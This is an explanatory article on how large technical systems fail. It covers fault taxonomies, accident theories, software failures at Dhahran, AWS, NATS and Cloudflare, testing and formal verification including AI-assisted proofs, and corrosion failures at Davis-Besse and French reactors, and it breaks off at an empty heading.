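# How large technical systems fail: software faults, corrosion, human error and the case for and against relying on AI

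## What large technical systems are and how their failures are described

A large technical system is a set of machines, computers, people and working rules that together supply a service, such as electricity, air travel or clean water, to many users. Automation handles most of the minute-by-minute operation. People set its goals, monitor it, repair the equipment and take over when the automation cannot handle a situation. Power grids, air traffic control, chemical plants, cloud computing services and air defence networks all work this way. When one of them breaks down, the loss can affect a whole country, and the cause is seldom a single broken part. Much of the vocabulary for describing such breakdowns dates from the years after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, in which more than half of a reactor core melted.

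### The parts of a power grid

Power stations, wind farms and solar plants supply an electricity grid with alternating current through transformers, which raise the voltage so that the power can travel far with small losses. Transmission lines carry it to substations, where other transformers lower the voltage in stages for factories and homes. *August 14th Blackout*, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official inquiry into a 2003 power cut that affected some 50 million people, reported that the North American system had more than 320,000 kilometres of high-voltage line, 950,000 megawatts of generating capacity and nearly 3,500 utility organisations. The system consists of a few separate alternating-current networks joined by limited direct-current links, although the inquiry called it one large, interconnected machine.

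Frequency and voltage show whether such a network is working properly. Frequency, 50 cycles per second in Europe, drops throughout the network when customers draw more power than the generators supply. Voltage varies from place to place and depends heavily on reactive power, the energy that flows back and forth between lines and equipment without doing any work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage, and supplying it raises the voltage. A long line carrying little current supplies reactive power, so voltage tends to rise when lines are lightly loaded.

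Sensors in the substations measure these quantities and send the readings over a communications network to a control room. Operators there send commands back, for instance to open a circuit breaker (a very large switch) or to ask a power station for more output. Together, the computers, sensors and actuators make up an industrial control system. NIST, the US standards institute, classes such systems as "operational technology", meaning programmable equipment that monitors or changes something physical. Some of this equipment acts automatically. For example, a protective relay monitors one line or generator and disconnects it within a fraction of a second if a reading passes a preset limit. That limit is part of the relay's configuration, the settings that control how equipment behaves, as distinct from its code. Maintenance crews test the relays, replace worn parts and tell the control room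 which equipment is out of service. If their reports are wrong, the operators make decisions based on incorrect information about the grid.

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost all power. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, describes this as Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and its first caused by excessively high voltage. Most of the ideas engineers use to describe failure apply to the half-minute in which the grid failed.

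### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who study dependable computing distinguish between failures, errors and faults, words that mean much the same in everyday speech. The standard definitions come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. A failure is an event in which the service that users receive departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

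Suppose a technician sets the voltage limit in a generator's relay too low. The wrong setting is a fault. The generator runs normally for years because the voltage stays well below the limit. Then the voltage rises above the limit, though still well within what the generator can withstand. The relay wrongly registers the voltage as dangerous, which is an error. It opens the breaker and the generator stops supplying power, which is a failure.

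For years the wrong setting was a latent fault, a defect that has no visible effect until particular conditions occur. Avižienis and colleagues call such a fault "dormant". The trigger is the event or combination of conditions that turns a latent fault into a failure, and it can be quite ordinary. In Spain, ENTSO-E's investigators found many protection settings that departed from the requirements or did not suit the grid. These settings did no visible harm until the voltage rose fast. At 12:32:57 a generator's transformer disconnected, Granada lost 355 megawatts of wind and solar output, and the voltage rose further.

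Many errors never reach the user. A spare component may take over, or the computer may overwrite the wrong value before anything reads it. A system can therefore contain many faults and some errors and still have high availability (the share of time it is working).

A component's failure is also a fault in whatever larger system contains or depends on it. The relay's failure is a fault in the power plant, the plant's failure is a fault in the grid, and the grid's failure is a fault for every hospital that has to start its diesel generators. One can follow this chain up or down as far as one likes, so somebody has to decide which point on it to call the fault, which is one reason for the cautious word "adjudged".

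### Complexity and coupling

Chains of faults and failures spread much more easily through some systems than others. In *Accidents, Normal*, the sociologist Charles Perrow summarises a theory he developed from the Three Mile Island accident. The theory sorts systems by two properties.

Interactive complexity is the potential for parts to affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot readily see or understand. It goes with shared connections, feedback loops, equipment packed close together and instruments that measure things only indirectly. The opposite is a linear system, in which one step follows another and a fault shows up where one would expect it. Tight coupling is a link between parts with so little slack that trouble in one reaches the next before anyone can step in. Processes cannot wait, the order of steps is fixed, and the only substitutes are those that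 the designers provided. Perrow drew the two properties as the axes of a chart, and four of his examples occupy its corners:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear power plant |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly line | University |

A dam failure is easy to understand but may be impossible to stop. A university is full of unexpected interactions, but it has plenty of slack. A colleague can cover for an absent teacher, and a dean can reverse a bad decision next term. On an assembly line, a breakdown in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with one near the end. A nuclear plant has unexpected interactions and little slack. At Three Mile Island, by Perrow's account, four failures coincided. Three had happened before, and operators could easily have dealt with any of the four alone. Together they produced instrument readings that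 were correct but misleading, and the operators made things worse by following their training.

Perrow calls this a system accident. He excludes Chernobyl, the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster and the Bhopal gas leak because he attributes them to large, avoidable mistakes. He considers component failure accidents, in which something breaks or someone makes an obvious mistake, far more common. He also concluded that systems with both properties will have accidents whatever their owners do, though this is much disputed.

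A grid has some slack over the course of a day, because operators can replace a megawatt from a coal plant with one from a dam, but it has almost none over seconds. Spain's last alternating-current links with France and Morocco opened 24 seconds after the loss of output in Granada. Shunt reactors, large coils that lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power, could have helped, but Spanish operators connected them by hand. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use, and connecting the rest took longer than the time that remained.

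Engineers can change a system's position on the chart by loosening the links between its parts. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of air traffic control. Its designers deliberately divided the sky into sectors with strictly limited handovers between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to notice and correct a mistake. This spacing reduces the number of aircraft the same airspace can handle.

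### Layers of defence and loops of control

Designers of hazardous systems expect things to go wrong and add safeguards. In *Human error*, the psychologist James Reason (2000) pictures these safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese in a row. Some are engineered, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, while others are people or procedures. Every slice has holes that open, close and move, and harm occurs when holes in many slices line up for a moment and let a hazard through. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee, 2020) traces how the picture developed over about ten years, with direct influence from Reason's collaborator John Wreathall.

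Reason attributes the holes to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are slips, mistakes and rule violations by people in direct contact with the system, and their effects are usually brief. Latent conditions result from earlier decisions by designers, managers and writers of procedures, and may remain in the system for years. They include more than latent faults. An understaffed night shift, for example, is a latent condition even if all the equipment works. The distinction is useful in practice because an inspector can find an unworkable procedure in advance, while nobody can predict exactly which slip an operator will make.

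The Spanish grid had several layers of defence. Generators were supposed to help control the voltage, but many renewable plants kept their reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output and so did not respond to voltage. The rules for conventional plants did not specify how they should behave while the voltage was changing, and some plants did not meet even the existing requirements. Operators had to switch the shunt reactors manually. As a last resort, automatic defence plans cut off customers to save the rest of the grid. These plans worked but could not stop the collapse, because they were suited to correcting a shortage of power, not lowering a high voltage.

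Reason's picture fits this well as a list of what was missing. It fits less well if the holes are taken to have lined up by bad luck, because one fast rise in voltage exposed the weakness in every layer. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, the engineer Nancy Leveson draws on Jens Rasmussen's work to argue that major accidents often come from a steady drift towards danger under pressure to cut costs, and much less from independent failures that happen to coincide. Before the 1984 leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands, the pesticide plant's owners had eliminated refrigeration, put off maintenance and reduced the workforce. Leveson writes that with the plant in that state, if one slip had not set off the accident, another would have.

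Her own model treats safety as a problem of control. A safe system keeps its behaviour within certain constraints, and an accident means that the people and devices responsible did not adequately enforce them. This covers accidents that are hard to describe in terms of broken parts. At a chemical plant in England, a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of cooling water that carried off the heat. The programmers had been told that if anything went wrong in the plant, the computer should leave all its controls as they were and sound an alarm. One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, so it sounded the alarm and froze the controls. Catalyst had just gone in and the cooling water had only begun to increase, so the water stayed at a trickle while the reaction heated up. The reactor overheated, a relief valve lifted, and the contents went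 into the atmosphere.

Every component, including the software, had done what its specification required. Avižienis and colleagues would still find a fault in the specification, so the two vocabularies can be reconciled, but they lead engineers to different remedies. To prevent the release, somebody had to ask beforehand whether "leave everything as it is" was safe at every stage of the reaction. Better sensors or a second computer with the same instructions would not have prevented it. For the same reason, Leveson holds that engineers can measure a valve's reliability on a test bench but cannot say whether the valve is safe without knowing the plant around it.

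### Why a single root cause misleads

*How Complex Systems Fail* (1998), a set of eighteen short propositions that the physician Richard Cook wrote with hospitals in mind, argues that complex systems are always full of latent conditions. Removing all these flaws would cost too much, and it is hard to tell in advance which ones matter. The flaws also change as staff, equipment and procedures change. The systems still run, in what Cook calls "degraded mode", because they have spare capacity and because people constantly adjust and work around the defects. In his view, a catastrophe requires several small failures to combine, each of them necessary and none sufficient.

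Cook offers these as general truths and gives no data, and the claim that accidents require several failures is too strong as a universal law. Perrow's dam can fail because one component did, and in Leveson's reactor nothing failed except, arguably, the instructions. But the claim describes systems with many layers of defence well, and those are the systems Cook has in mind. It also explains why a review after an accident nearly always finds a list of known defects, as would a review of the same system while it was working normally.

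This is why Cook calls the search for a "root cause" fundamentally wrong. Leveson reaches a similar view. Investigators trace events backwards, and because there is always an earlier event, they have to stop somewhere. If they want someone to blame, they tend to stop at the first suitable person. In 1995 an American Airlines jet crashed near Cali in Colombia after a pilot, meaning to select a radio beacon called Rozo, typed R into the flight computer. R was the code for a different beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations of the link between the keystroke and the turn. One is that the pilot did not check the new course. Others are that the printed chart labelled Rozo as R while the computer needed all four letters, that the display gave no sign that the first beacon on its list was not the nearest, that the airline had not warned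 its crews about duplicate codes, and that no worldwide standard governed the databases. Each explanation is logically complete, but an airline that settles on the first will retrain its pilots and leave the other problems unfixed.

Perrow argues that investigators who find conditions A and B at the site of an accident tend to blame them, while nobody checks the plants that had both and ran without trouble. Some further condition may explain why one plant had an accident and the others did not.

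Reason would have investigators ask how and why each defence failed before asking who blundered. Leveson would have them ask which constraint the system violated and why the controls did not enforce it. The Iberian inquiry took a similar approach. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes how a panel of 49 experts, led by two from grid operators that the blackout had not affected, first established the sequence of events and published it in October 2025, and only then turned to causes. The panel kept the phrase "root cause" but drew a tree of interacting factors, with recommendations for each, and left questions of legal liability to the national authorities. A weakness of such a tree is that it does not show which factor to fix first. In Spain the candidates included the generators' protection settings, the rules on voltage control and the hand-operated reactors, which belong to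 different owners with different budgets.

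## How software faults stay hidden and then stop a system

Program code does not wear out with use, and its millionth run follows the same instructions as its first. *Software Never Fails*, an Entropic Thoughts essay on safety engineering, compares a program with a fan. A fan blade breaks at a particular moment, whereas a mistake in a program is part of its design and is present from the first minute of deployment, even if nobody notices it for years. The service can still fail, but it does so because of a fault that people introduced when they wrote the program or later changed it.

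The essay's estimate, based on studies it does not name, is that programmers add a bug for every 10 to 100 lines they write. Reviewers and testers remove most of them. The rest are latent faults, and a program's age is a poor guide to when one will cause a failure. That happens only when the conditions around the program trigger the fault. A longer running time, an unusual delay, an odd input and a bigger file have each triggered a fault that stopped a major system.

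### Dhahran, 1991: an error that grew with running time

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot air defence battery assigned to protect the local air base did not try to intercept the missile. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US congressional audit office (GAO), traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

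Once a Patriot's radar has detected a possible Scud, the computer predicts where the missile will be at the next look and processes only a small area around that point, the range gate. The prediction depends on the target's speed and on the time. The system's clock counted whole tenths of a second from the moment of switching on, and the computer multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, however, 0.1 has endlessly repeating digits, as one third does in decimal. The computer's registers (its temporary stores for numbers) held only 24 bits, so it cut the number short. The computer scientist Robert Skeel worked out the consequence in 1992: the stored value was too small by one part in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, according to Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*. The rest is multiplication:

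- Error in each tenth of a second: 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.000000095 seconds
- Tenths of a second in 100 hours: 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000
- Clock error after 100 hours: about 0.3433 seconds
- Distance a missile covers in that time at 2,000 metres per second: about 687 metres

The audit office's own figures show the error building up:

| Hours since switching on | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
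|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The distances imply a speed of about 2,000 metres per second. The same report elsewhere gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour, which would make the final shift closer to 575 metres. The difference hardly matters, because Army officials said the system lost its target once the gate had shifted by half, after about 20 hours, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

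Skeel noticed that this explanation was incomplete. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both readings are slow by the same proportion, the difference between them is wrong by only a millionth. He found that a repair had kept the errors from cancelling. While adapting the software to fast ballistic missiles, programmers had added a routine that converted the time more accurately, but they did not insert it in all of the half a dozen or so places that needed it. The computer therefore subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, which left the whole accumulated error in the result.

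Running the Patriot continuously triggered the failure. Its designers had expected it to face Soviet aircraft in Europe and to spend only a few hours in one place. On 11 February the Army received Israeli data showing a 20% shift after eight hours. Officials thought the Israeli case was unusual but wrote a correction, which they released on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how many hours was too long. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Even an earlier correction might not have saved the barracks, since Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

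### Amazon Web Services, October 2025: two updates in the wrong order

A race condition is a fault in which the result depends on which of several processes finishes first. Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, a race condition cut off the database service DynamoDB in the Northern Virginia region of Amazon Web Services (AWS). Many other parts of AWS rely on DynamoDB. Heise's *AWS Outage* (2025) reported that the messaging service Signal went down for hours, along with Amazon's video and music streaming.

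A computer that wants to use DynamoDB first looks up its name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address directory. The answer is the numerical address of a load balancer, a machine that shares out requests among many servers. AWS has hundreds of load balancers in each region and uses automation to keep their entries current. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes two programs. The Planner writes a succession of plans, each listing the load balancers and their shares of the traffic. The Enactor puts the plans into effect. Three copies of the Enactor run in separate groups of data centres, so that the work continues if one group is lost. On that night two of them, here A and B, collided:

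1. Enactor A picked up a plan, checked that it was newer than the one in force and began applying it to DynamoDB's various names. It ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans. Enactor B took one of these and quickly applied it everywhere.
3. B then started its clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. A reached DynamoDB's main regional name and wrote its old plan over B's new one. Its check from step 1 was out of date by now, and A did not repeat it.
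5. B's clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the one in force. Every address under the main name disappeared.

The deletion also left the records in a state that blocked all three Enactors from applying any later plan, so people had to repair them by hand. Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, explained some of the difficulties in a talk that Kazuya published in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. The Enactors used locks to take turns, but each name had its own lock, and the designers believed two Enactors could safely work at once. During the outage the directory returned a normal reply with no addresses and no error message. The records were also named with long random identifiers, which worked well for machines but slowed down tired engineers reading them in the middle of the night.

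Engineers identified the DNS fault within 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but full recovery took almost 12 more hours. The system that starts new virtual machines holds a lease on each physical server and depends on DynamoDB to renew it. Leases had been running out since the outage began. When DynamoDB returned, the system tried to renew leases on so many servers that attempts timed out before they finished, and each one went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. engineers began limiting new work and restarting the lease managers, which cleared the queues by 5:28. A backlog of network settings followed. New machines went into service before their settings arrived, so automatic health checks failed and took working equipment out of use. AWS dates the end of the disruption to 2:20 p.m., fourteen and a half hours after it began. It switched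 off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct the race condition.

### UK air traffic control, August 2023: a valid flight plan

Rare input, even when it is valid, can trigger a hidden software fault, as rare timing did at AWS. At 08:32 on 28 August 2023, a public holiday, a computer at the UK's main air traffic control centre received the plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The computer extracted the British part of each route for the controllers. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) describes the plan as "fully compliant" with international requirements.

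The software had to find the points where the aircraft would enter and leave UK airspace. Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans in Europe, adds extra waypoints to each route, and the software accepted an exit point only if it also appeared in the airline's original plan. It found the entry point but rejected the first two candidates for the exit because Eurocontrol had added them. The third was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan also contained DVL, but as the code for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software matched the codes and produced a route on which the aircraft left UK airspace well before entering it.

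The main computer shut down, as it was programmed to do when given an impossible route, so that no corrupt data could reach a controller. The backup computer, which ran the same software, then processed the same plan and shut down too. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds. Staff could type in only about 60 plans an hour, compared with the 800 that the computers handled at busy times, so air traffic managers had to restrict flights. The message containing the plan stayed at the front of its queue and stopped the system again at every restart, until the manufacturer's engineers showed NATS, the air traffic control company, how to set it aside. Automatic processing resumed after almost six hours. No safety incidents followed, but the failure affected over 700,000 people and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million.

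NATS's own investigation found that a flight plan had to combine six attributes to cause the failure. The system had processed more than 15 million plans since 2018 without encountering that combination. Nobody could test every combination, as NATS argued, but this one involved a known problem. More than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share a code with another. In a design guide for the manufacturer, NATS had described how to handle duplicates, but the manufacturer's programmers left that logic out by mistake. The review panel thought tests should have shown whether the code followed the guide.

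In July 2024 the panel also reported that the original 2018 software had contained a separate check that would have sent the nonsensical route to a person and carried on with the other plans. The manufacturer rewrote much of the program in 2021, and the new version lacked the check. That version was therefore about two years old when it failed, and the plans that its predecessor had processed were no evidence that it was safe.

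### Cloudflare, November 2025: a limit well above normal use

Cloudflare runs a network between websites and their visitors that delivers pages and filters out attacks. On 18 November 2025 it began returning error pages in place of many customers' sites. ThousandEyes (2025), a network monitoring service, listed X, OpenAI and Anthropic among those affected.

The fault lay in a component that estimates whether each request comes from a person or an automated program. It uses a machine-learning model, which reads a file of "features", the traits that the model takes into account. Cloudflare (2025) explained in its report that the component reserved memory in advance for at most 200 features, and that the file normally held about 60. At 11:05 UTC engineers changed the permissions on the database that produced the file, as part of a security improvement. The query that listed the features did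 not specify which part of the database to search. Under the new permissions it also found a second set of tables, and duplicate entries pushed the file over the limit. (Cloudflare writes that the file doubled in size, although doubling 60 features would give only 120.)

The newer version of Cloudflare's software checked the limit, but its programmers had not written code to handle a file that exceeded it, so the program crashed. The older version kept running and gave every request a score of zero, which indicated an automated program. Customers who blocked such programs therefore blocked people as well. This second failure is harder to spot because the only evidence is a plausible but wrong score.

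Diagnosis took about three hours. The database generated a new file every five minutes, but only the parts of it with the new permissions produced bad files, so the network kept failing and recovering. Engineers suspected an attack, particularly when Cloudflare's status page, hosted by another company, happened to go down at the same time. They sent out an older, correct file at 14:30, and all services were normal by 17:06.

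### Why testing misses these faults

A test runs the software on chosen inputs for a chosen time, and it covers only the timings that happen to occur. No one can try all the possibilities, because they multiply so quickly. Two processes of three steps each can interleave in 20 ways. With ten steps each, they can interleave in 184,756 ways, and a third ten-step process raises the number to about 5.5 trillion. Nearly all of these orders may be harmless. A test system under light load also tends to repeat the same few orders, whereas the AWS race could happen only if one Enactor was exceptionally slow while another was cleaning up.

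A long record of normal service is weaker evidence of reliability than it appears. Suppose all 15 million of NATS's flight plans had gone through the version that failed. By a standard statistical rule, that many successes in a row could not rule out, at 95% confidence, a failure rate as high as one in five million. NATS was processing about three million plans a year, so that rate would mean a shutdown about every 20 months. The calculation also assumes that future plans will resemble past ones, and a similar assumption was wrong at Dhahran. A Patriot could have passed any number of four-hour tests, because each one started with the clock at zero.

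In hindsight, each of the four faults had a simple test that needed no special equipment. Testers could have advanced the clock by 100 hours, paused an Enactor just after its check, filed a flight plan with the same code on each side of Britain, or loaded 201 features. Nobody had a reason to think of these tests, though in two of the cases people had come close. NATS had written down the problem of duplicate codes, and Cloudflare's programmers had written a check for the limit.

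### What fuzzing and formal proof can exclude

Engineers have two ways to rely less on somebody thinking of the right test. The one that takes less work is fuzzing, in which a program generates huge numbers of random or distorted inputs, runs the software on each one and reports any crash. The better fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new parts of the code and vary them further. Fuzzers routinely produce oversized files, so fuzzing was well suited to finding the fault behind the Cloudflare crash. It is much less suited to finding races, because they depend on the order of events, which is not part of the input. A fuzzer also cannot detect a wrong answer that looks normal, such as a score of zero, unless someone has supplied a rule for spotting it. Even when a fuzzer finds nothing, inputs it did not try may still trigger a fault.

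Formal methods are meant to cover every case. Model checking, one such method, starts from a simplified description of a system and a rule that the system must never break. The checker works through every state that the description allows and prints the steps leading to any violation. After the AWS outage, Younas (2025) reproduced the race with the model checker Spin, though he acknowledged that he already knew what to look for. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) repeated the exercise in TLA+, a language for describing such systems, with the rule that no Enactor may delete the active plan. The checker found a violation only when the model split an Enactor's work into three actions (receive a plan, apply it, clean up) instead of treating it as a single uninterrupted action.

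A model checker's result applies only to the model, so engineers have to decide which parts of the system to model and in how much detail. Amazon's engineers had already used the technique on DynamoDB. In a paper that Markus quoted on a TLA+ discussion list, they describe checking the protocol that copies data between machines and catching subtle bugs before release. The race condition was in the DNS automation, outside that protocol.

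The most demanding method is to prove mathematically that the code meets its specification for all possible inputs, and to have a computer check each step. Cost has kept this rare. *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), a post from the developers of Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, reports that the proofs for CompCert, a verified compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions), have eight times as many lines as the compiler. A proof also does not check whether its specification and its assumptions about the outside world are right. A proof that the Patriot's tracking was accurate for a few hours of running would have been correct but would not have applied at Dhahran. The software in Leveson's chemical reactor would also have passed, because it did exactly what its specification required. A proof might have helped more in the UK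 failure, since the necessary logic existed on paper, but NATS had not turned every step in its guide into a formal requirement, and a proof would have covered only the steps that were formal requirements.

### How AI has changed the search for defects

Since 2025 AI has been changing how much effort formal verification takes. In December of that year the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring it into ordinary use. Language models sometimes produce nonsense, but Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) argues that this hardly matters when they write proofs, because a small, trustworthy proof checker rejects every invalid one and the model can try again. He also expects demand to rise, because people will want more than a human reviewer's opinion of AI-written code.

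Researchers had already begun to test the idea. Willison (2025), a software developer's weblog, cites a March 2025 study in which JetBrains Research got promising results from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in three verification languages. Dafny's developers built a tool that uses a language model to write the hints their verifier needs when it cannot complete a proof. Writing these hints requires training in logic that most programmers lack. Projects from 2026 apply AI to larger parts of the task. In *TLA-Verus* (2026), AI agents generate and prove the statements that make up a proof about a system's behaviour over time. *Specula* (2026) automates model checking, the method that exposed the AWS race, for system code. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) measures how well AI can prove the correctness of specifications for real systems, and cites an October 2026 Anthropic post for the claim that language models are making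 verification feasible "at a much larger scale".

Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* suggests that security may come to depend on proving that software has no vulnerabilities rather than racing to patch them. Galois sells formal methods, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but it is right that AI systems have solved open mathematical problems and turned recent human proofs into a form that computers can check. The argument is weaker on what to prove, because a checker can reject a bad proof but cannot detect that the specification omits duplicate waypoints or assumes that nobody will run a missile battery for four days.

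The TLA+ reconstruction of the AWS race used ChatGPT to translate Younas's model from another modelling language. The translation was mostly usable, but it treated the Enactor's work as one uninterrupted action, which removed the fault the model was supposed to show. The author knew that a race existed and corrected the model. Someone checking a new design would not have known this, and the check would have found no fault. AI models have improved a great deal since late 2025, but a person or a second tool still has to check that a formal model matches the system it describes.

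AI also helps after a failure. Howard's team used the Amazon Q assistant to analyse logs from the outage and to help validate formal models. Attackers can also use AI to find faults and exploit them before the owners correct them. In April 2026 Anthropic was limiting access to its Claude Mythos model to security researchers, under a programme named Project Glasswing.

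## How corrosion, moisture and wear cause failures

Pipes, transformers and chips decay with age, unlike program code. Steel rusts, insulation takes up water and electrical contacts tarnish. These faults are hidden at first, like those in software, and they grow. An engineer who knows how fast a part decays can replace it before it fails. Several large failures happened because people misjudged the rate, or knew of the damage and did not act.

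### How metal corrodes

Corrosion in wet conditions works like a small battery. At one spot on the metal, the anode, atoms dissolve into the water and leave electrons behind. The electrons flow through the metal to another spot, the cathode, where a second reaction uses them up. The water between the two spots is the electrolyte: it carries charged particles and so completes the circuit. On a wet steel plate, anode and cathode may be a fraction of a millimetre apart. The usual reactions are:

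- Anode: Fe → Fe²⁺ + 2e⁻
- Cathode: O₂ + 2H₂O + 4e⁻ → 4OH⁻

The dissolved iron then combines with oxygen and water to form rust. Paint slows the process by keeping water off the steel. A block of zinc bolted to a ship's hull protects the steel by becoming the anode and dissolving instead.

Each iron atom that dissolves gives up two electrons, so the current reveals how much metal is disappearing. Faraday's law gives the rate as *iM/nFρ*, where *i* is the current per unit of area, *M* the metal's atomic mass, *n* the number of electrons per atom, *F* Faraday's constant (the charge on a fixed quantity of electrons) and *ρ* the density. For iron at 10 microamps per square centimetre:

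- Rate: (0.00001 × 55.85) ÷ (2 × 96,485 × 7.87) ≈ 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ centimetres per second
- Over a year of 31.6 million seconds: about 0.116 millimetres
- Time to use up 3 millimetres of spare thickness: about 26 years

Designers add spare thickness, called a corrosion allowance, to many tanks and pipes. It works well against uniform corrosion, which thins the whole surface at a similar rate.

The calculation is unreliable for pitting. Stainless steel and some other metals are protected by a thin film of oxide. Where salt breaks the film, a small patch of bare metal becomes the anode, and the large intact surface around it acts as the cathode. The water inside the pit turns acidic and draws in more salt, which keeps the film from re-forming. Suppose the current in the example above all comes from 1% of the surface. The metal there dissolves 100 times as fast, at 11.6 millimetres a year, and a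 pit goes through the 3-millimetre allowance in about three months. By then the steel has lost an average of 0.03 millimetres over the whole surface. Real pits tend to slow down as they deepen, so they would usually take longer, but a pipe can still leak while its average thickness is close to new.

Stress corrosion cracking removes very little metal. It occurs only when a susceptible alloy is under tension in a particular chemical environment. The tension can come from pressure, heat or a weld that shrank as it cooled. A crack then grows through the metal while the surface still looks sound.

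### Davis-Besse, 2002: a hole in a reactor lid

The Davis-Besse nuclear power station in Ohio shut down for refuelling in February 2002. Its reactor vessel had a domed carbon-steel lid, or head, 6.63 inches (168 millimetres) thick. The control rods passed through the head in tubes called nozzles, made of a nickel alloy that resists general corrosion but can suffer stress corrosion cracking. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* (2008) reports that inspectors found signs of cracks right through the walls of three nozzles.

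Workers found the worse damage by accident. On 5 March, a nozzle tipped to one side as they withdrew the machine they had used to repair it. They examined the steel next to it and found a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches, according to NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*. The cavity went all the way through the carbon steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining about 9.5 millimetres thick to hold back the reactor's pressure, which it was not designed to do. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have begun to lose its cooling water. NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* states that the consequences would have stayed within regulatory limits, but calls such a failure unacceptable.

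Boric acid had dissolved the steel. Operators add it to the cooling water to help control the nuclear reaction, and when water leaks through a crack and evaporates, the acid stays behind. The industry and its regulator, the NRC, expected the leaking water to flash into steam and leave dry crystals, which do little harm. But tests that imitated a leaking nozzle had shown that boric acid in solution could eat away about 4 inches of steel a year. At that rate it would go through the Davis-Besse head in 20 months. A leak causing this much damage could be too small for the plant's detection systems to measure. Some NRC staff had these results, but most did not know about them.

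The NRC task force concluded that the event was preventable. A French reactor had shown nozzle cracking in 1991. In 1993 American plant owners argued that staff on routine inspection walks would notice boric acid damage well before it became dangerous, and the NRC agreed. In 2001, after inspectors found serious cracks at the Oconee plant in South Carolina, the NRC asked the most susceptible plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner wanted to wait for its spring refuelling, and they settled on 16 February. During the 2000 refuelling, the NRC's resident inspector had received a picture of rust and boric acid on the reactor head, which is included in a GAO report. Boric acid from other, less serious leaks was common on reactor heads of this design and could hide the traces of a leaking nozzle.

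### France, 2021 to 2023: cracks in a resistant steel

*Stress corrosion phenomenon detected on the safety injection system of Civaux NPP* (2021), a notice from France's nuclear safety authority (ASN), dates the discovery of an unexpected defect at the Civaux 1 reactor to 21 October 2021. During a ten-yearly ultrasonic inspection, the power company EDF picked up suspicious echoes from welds in the safety injection pipes, which carry emergency cooling water. EDF cut out the pipe sections, examined them in a laboratory and found stress corrosion cracks, although the pipes were made of a stainless steel that ASN describes as "considered to be resistant" to such damage.

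EDF shut down all four reactors of its newest design then in operation, and brought forward inspections at several others. About a third of French reactors went offline for inspections and repairs between 2021 and 2023, according to Energy Market Price's *Potential defects identified in French nuclear reactors* (2025). Nuclear output was about 361 terawatt-hours in 2021. It fell to 279 in 2022, according to Nuclear Engineering International, though cracking was not the only reason. A standardised fleet is cheaper to build and maintain, but one unforeseen defect can affect much of it at once. ASN had warned in 2013 that the electricity system needed enough spare capacity for such an event.

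By mid-2022, EDF's explanation was that a pipe's layout and the heat-related stresses on it seemed to matter most, so engineers could rank the reactors by susceptibility and inspect the likeliest ones first. Early in 2023 they found a crack at the Penly 1 reactor in a line they had ranked as not susceptible, partly because of its shape. The crack was 155 millimetres long, about a quarter of the way round the pipe, and up to 23 millimetres deep in a 27-millimetre wall, according to the official notice reproduced in Laka's *Stress corrosion*. Later inspections concentrated on welds that had been repaired during construction, a factor that the first ranking had not included. By February 2024 EDF had inspected 972 welds and found 54 cracks more than 2 millimetres deep.

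### North Hyde, 2025: a warning that nobody acted on

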